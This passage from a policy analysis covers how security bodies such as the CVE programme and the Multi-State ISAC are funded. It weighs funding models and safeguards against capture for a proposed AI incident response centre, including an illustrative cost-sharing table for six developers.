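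Two members of Congress want to put the CVE programme into law. Their amendment to the annual defence bill would let CISA keep unspent CVE money after the financial year ends and accept voluntary contributions from abroad. It would also let CISA's director appoint the rotating members of a new 15-seat board. Beardsley welcomes much of this but worries that explicit US control could drive other countries to build their own systems. The House had not voted on the amendment when it rejected the rules for debating the bill on 30 June. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that in August officials warned against rules that would limit the programme's ability to adapt.

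### The Multi-State ISAC

The Multi-State ISAC, run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, fared worse. Since 2010 it had been the federal government's main channel for round-the-clock monitoring of threats to state and local governments and for helping those governments respond. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million a year from the Center's funding, and on 30 September it let the rest of the agreement end.

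The Center kept the Multi-State ISAC going by charging for membership, which had been free. A large state can absorb a fee, but a small town or school district may leave, and attacks on it then go unreported. The department, which used to fund the Multi-State ISAC, was also its main rival, because it had wanted to replace the old arrangement with what Schumer's letter calls a "new model" of federal support.

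Schumer also points out that the department suspended funding that Congress had required. An appropriation therefore does not guarantee funding if the agency responsible for spending it does not want to.

Federal rules then made it harder for members to pay. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which distributes cybersecurity grants to states, at first banned recipients from spending them on the ISAC's services. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reported in July that recipients could now buy individual services, but not pay membership fees that bundle services. The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* tells governments that they can use the grants for membership too. Either the rule has changed again or the Center has separated its fee from its services.

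In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to restore the ISAC's annual funding and wrote to every governor asking them to support local cyberdefence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*). Even if the bill passes, the ISAC will have to win back the members it lost.

### Ways to pay

| Method | How long the money is secure | Who gains leverage | Main weakness |
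|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | A year at most | Congress and the agency that spends it | Shutdowns, and agencies that withhold the money |
| Multi-year contract | Until it expires | The contracting agency | A sudden stop at the end |
| Membership fees | Until members next renew | The largest members | Those who most need help may not be able to pay |
| Compulsory levy | As long as the law stands | Legislators | Slow to pass; payers may fight it in court |
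| Endowment | Indefinitely, if investments do well | The original donors | Needs a very large sum at the start |

The CVE contract shows how to make the second method safer. The contract should require the agency to decide on renewal a year before it expires, and should extend automatically for another year if the agency misses that date. The centre would then have at least 12 months to find another funder.

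Companies would find it harder to threaten to withhold a levy than a voluntary contribution, but they could still lobby the legislators who set it, so a levy doesn't prevent capture. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets nearly all its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and critics have long accused it of being too close to them.

An endowment that paid out 4% a year would need $400 million to produce $16 million annually. Few donors could afford that, and those with enough money might well have made it from AI.

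### Sharing $16 million among developers

Suppose a centre employs 40 analysts, including those on its night desk, and each costs $400,000 a year with computing and overheads, for a total of $16 million a year. Six developers split this in proportion to their AI revenue. If their combined AI revenue is $160 billion (an invented figure), each developer pays $100,000 per $1 billion of its AI revenue.

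The last two columns limit any payer to 25% of the budget. The other developers cover the shortfall in the first of these columns, and the government covers it in the second.

| Payer | AI revenue | Proportional share | 25% limit, others cover the gap | 25% limit, government covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $6.0 million | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| B | $50 billion | $5.0 million | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
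| C | $30 billion | $3.0 million | $4.0 million | $3.0 million |
| D | $10 billion | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
| E | $6 billion | $0.6 million | $1.2 million | $0.6 million |
| F | $4 billion | $0.4 million | $0.8 million | $0.4 million |
| Government | – | – | – | $3.0 million |

With proportional shares, developer A could threaten to withhold $6 million, which pays for 15 analysts. Two seats at the night desk take up 10.5 of the centre's 40 analysts, leaving 29.5 to investigate reports. Without A's money, only 14.5 would be left. Leaving would save A 0.01% of its revenue, so nobody would believe that it had left to save money.

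With the 25% limit, the most that any one funder can threaten to withdraw is $4 million, or the cost of ten analysts. But if the other developers cover the gap, the three smallest pay twice as much and C gains as much leverage as A. Government funding would avoid both problems, and the government's 19% share of the budget would also be under the limit. The limit does little if funders act together, since A and B would still provide half the budget.

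A reserve of $4 million would cover the loss of any one payer for a year. The centre could build it in two and a half years by charging everyone 10% extra. It should also collect each year's fees in advance, so that a developer can't stop paying in the middle of an investigation into its own agents.

Revenue is an imperfect basis for the fee, because a developer with few customers can still train a dangerous model. Charging per incident would be worse, because developers would save money by not reporting incidents.

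### Safeguards that other bodies have tried

**Fixed terms** protect an agency head only if the president respects them or a court enforces them. Members of the National Transportation Safety Board have fixed terms, and the law lets a president remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. The CVE amendment's similar protection for board members may prove equally weak.

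The CVE programme's board includes software companies, researchers and government officials, but it mostly gives advice, and MITRE makes the final decisions. A board can't tell whether a funder has attached conditions to its money unless it can see the contract. An AI centre's board should approve the budget and see every funding agreement, and members should leave the room when the board discusses their employer.

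METR has tested both publication rights and a strict limit on funders. It relies on donations and accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations. It has been willing to contradict developers in public, as it did over Anthropic's research speed-up. That is decent evidence that the funding limit works, though it did not stop Anthropic from redacting METR's evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum takes the opposite approach. Its member companies fund it and their representatives sit on its board. This suits a body whose members share sensitive information, and there is no public evidence that a member has used its fees to suppress a warning. But outsiders would be unlikely to find out if one had, since most of what the Forum handles stays among its members. If a response centre had the same structure, OpenAI's representative would have helped oversee the centre's work on Hugging Face.

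A centre that copied METR's rule could not charge developers membership fees. It could perhaps accept money from a government levy, because no developer could withdraw its share. The rule would also have to cover gifts from people who own large stakes in a developer. Banning these gifts would exclude some of the donors most interested in AI safety, so the centre might instead count the gifts towards that developer's 25% and publish the total.
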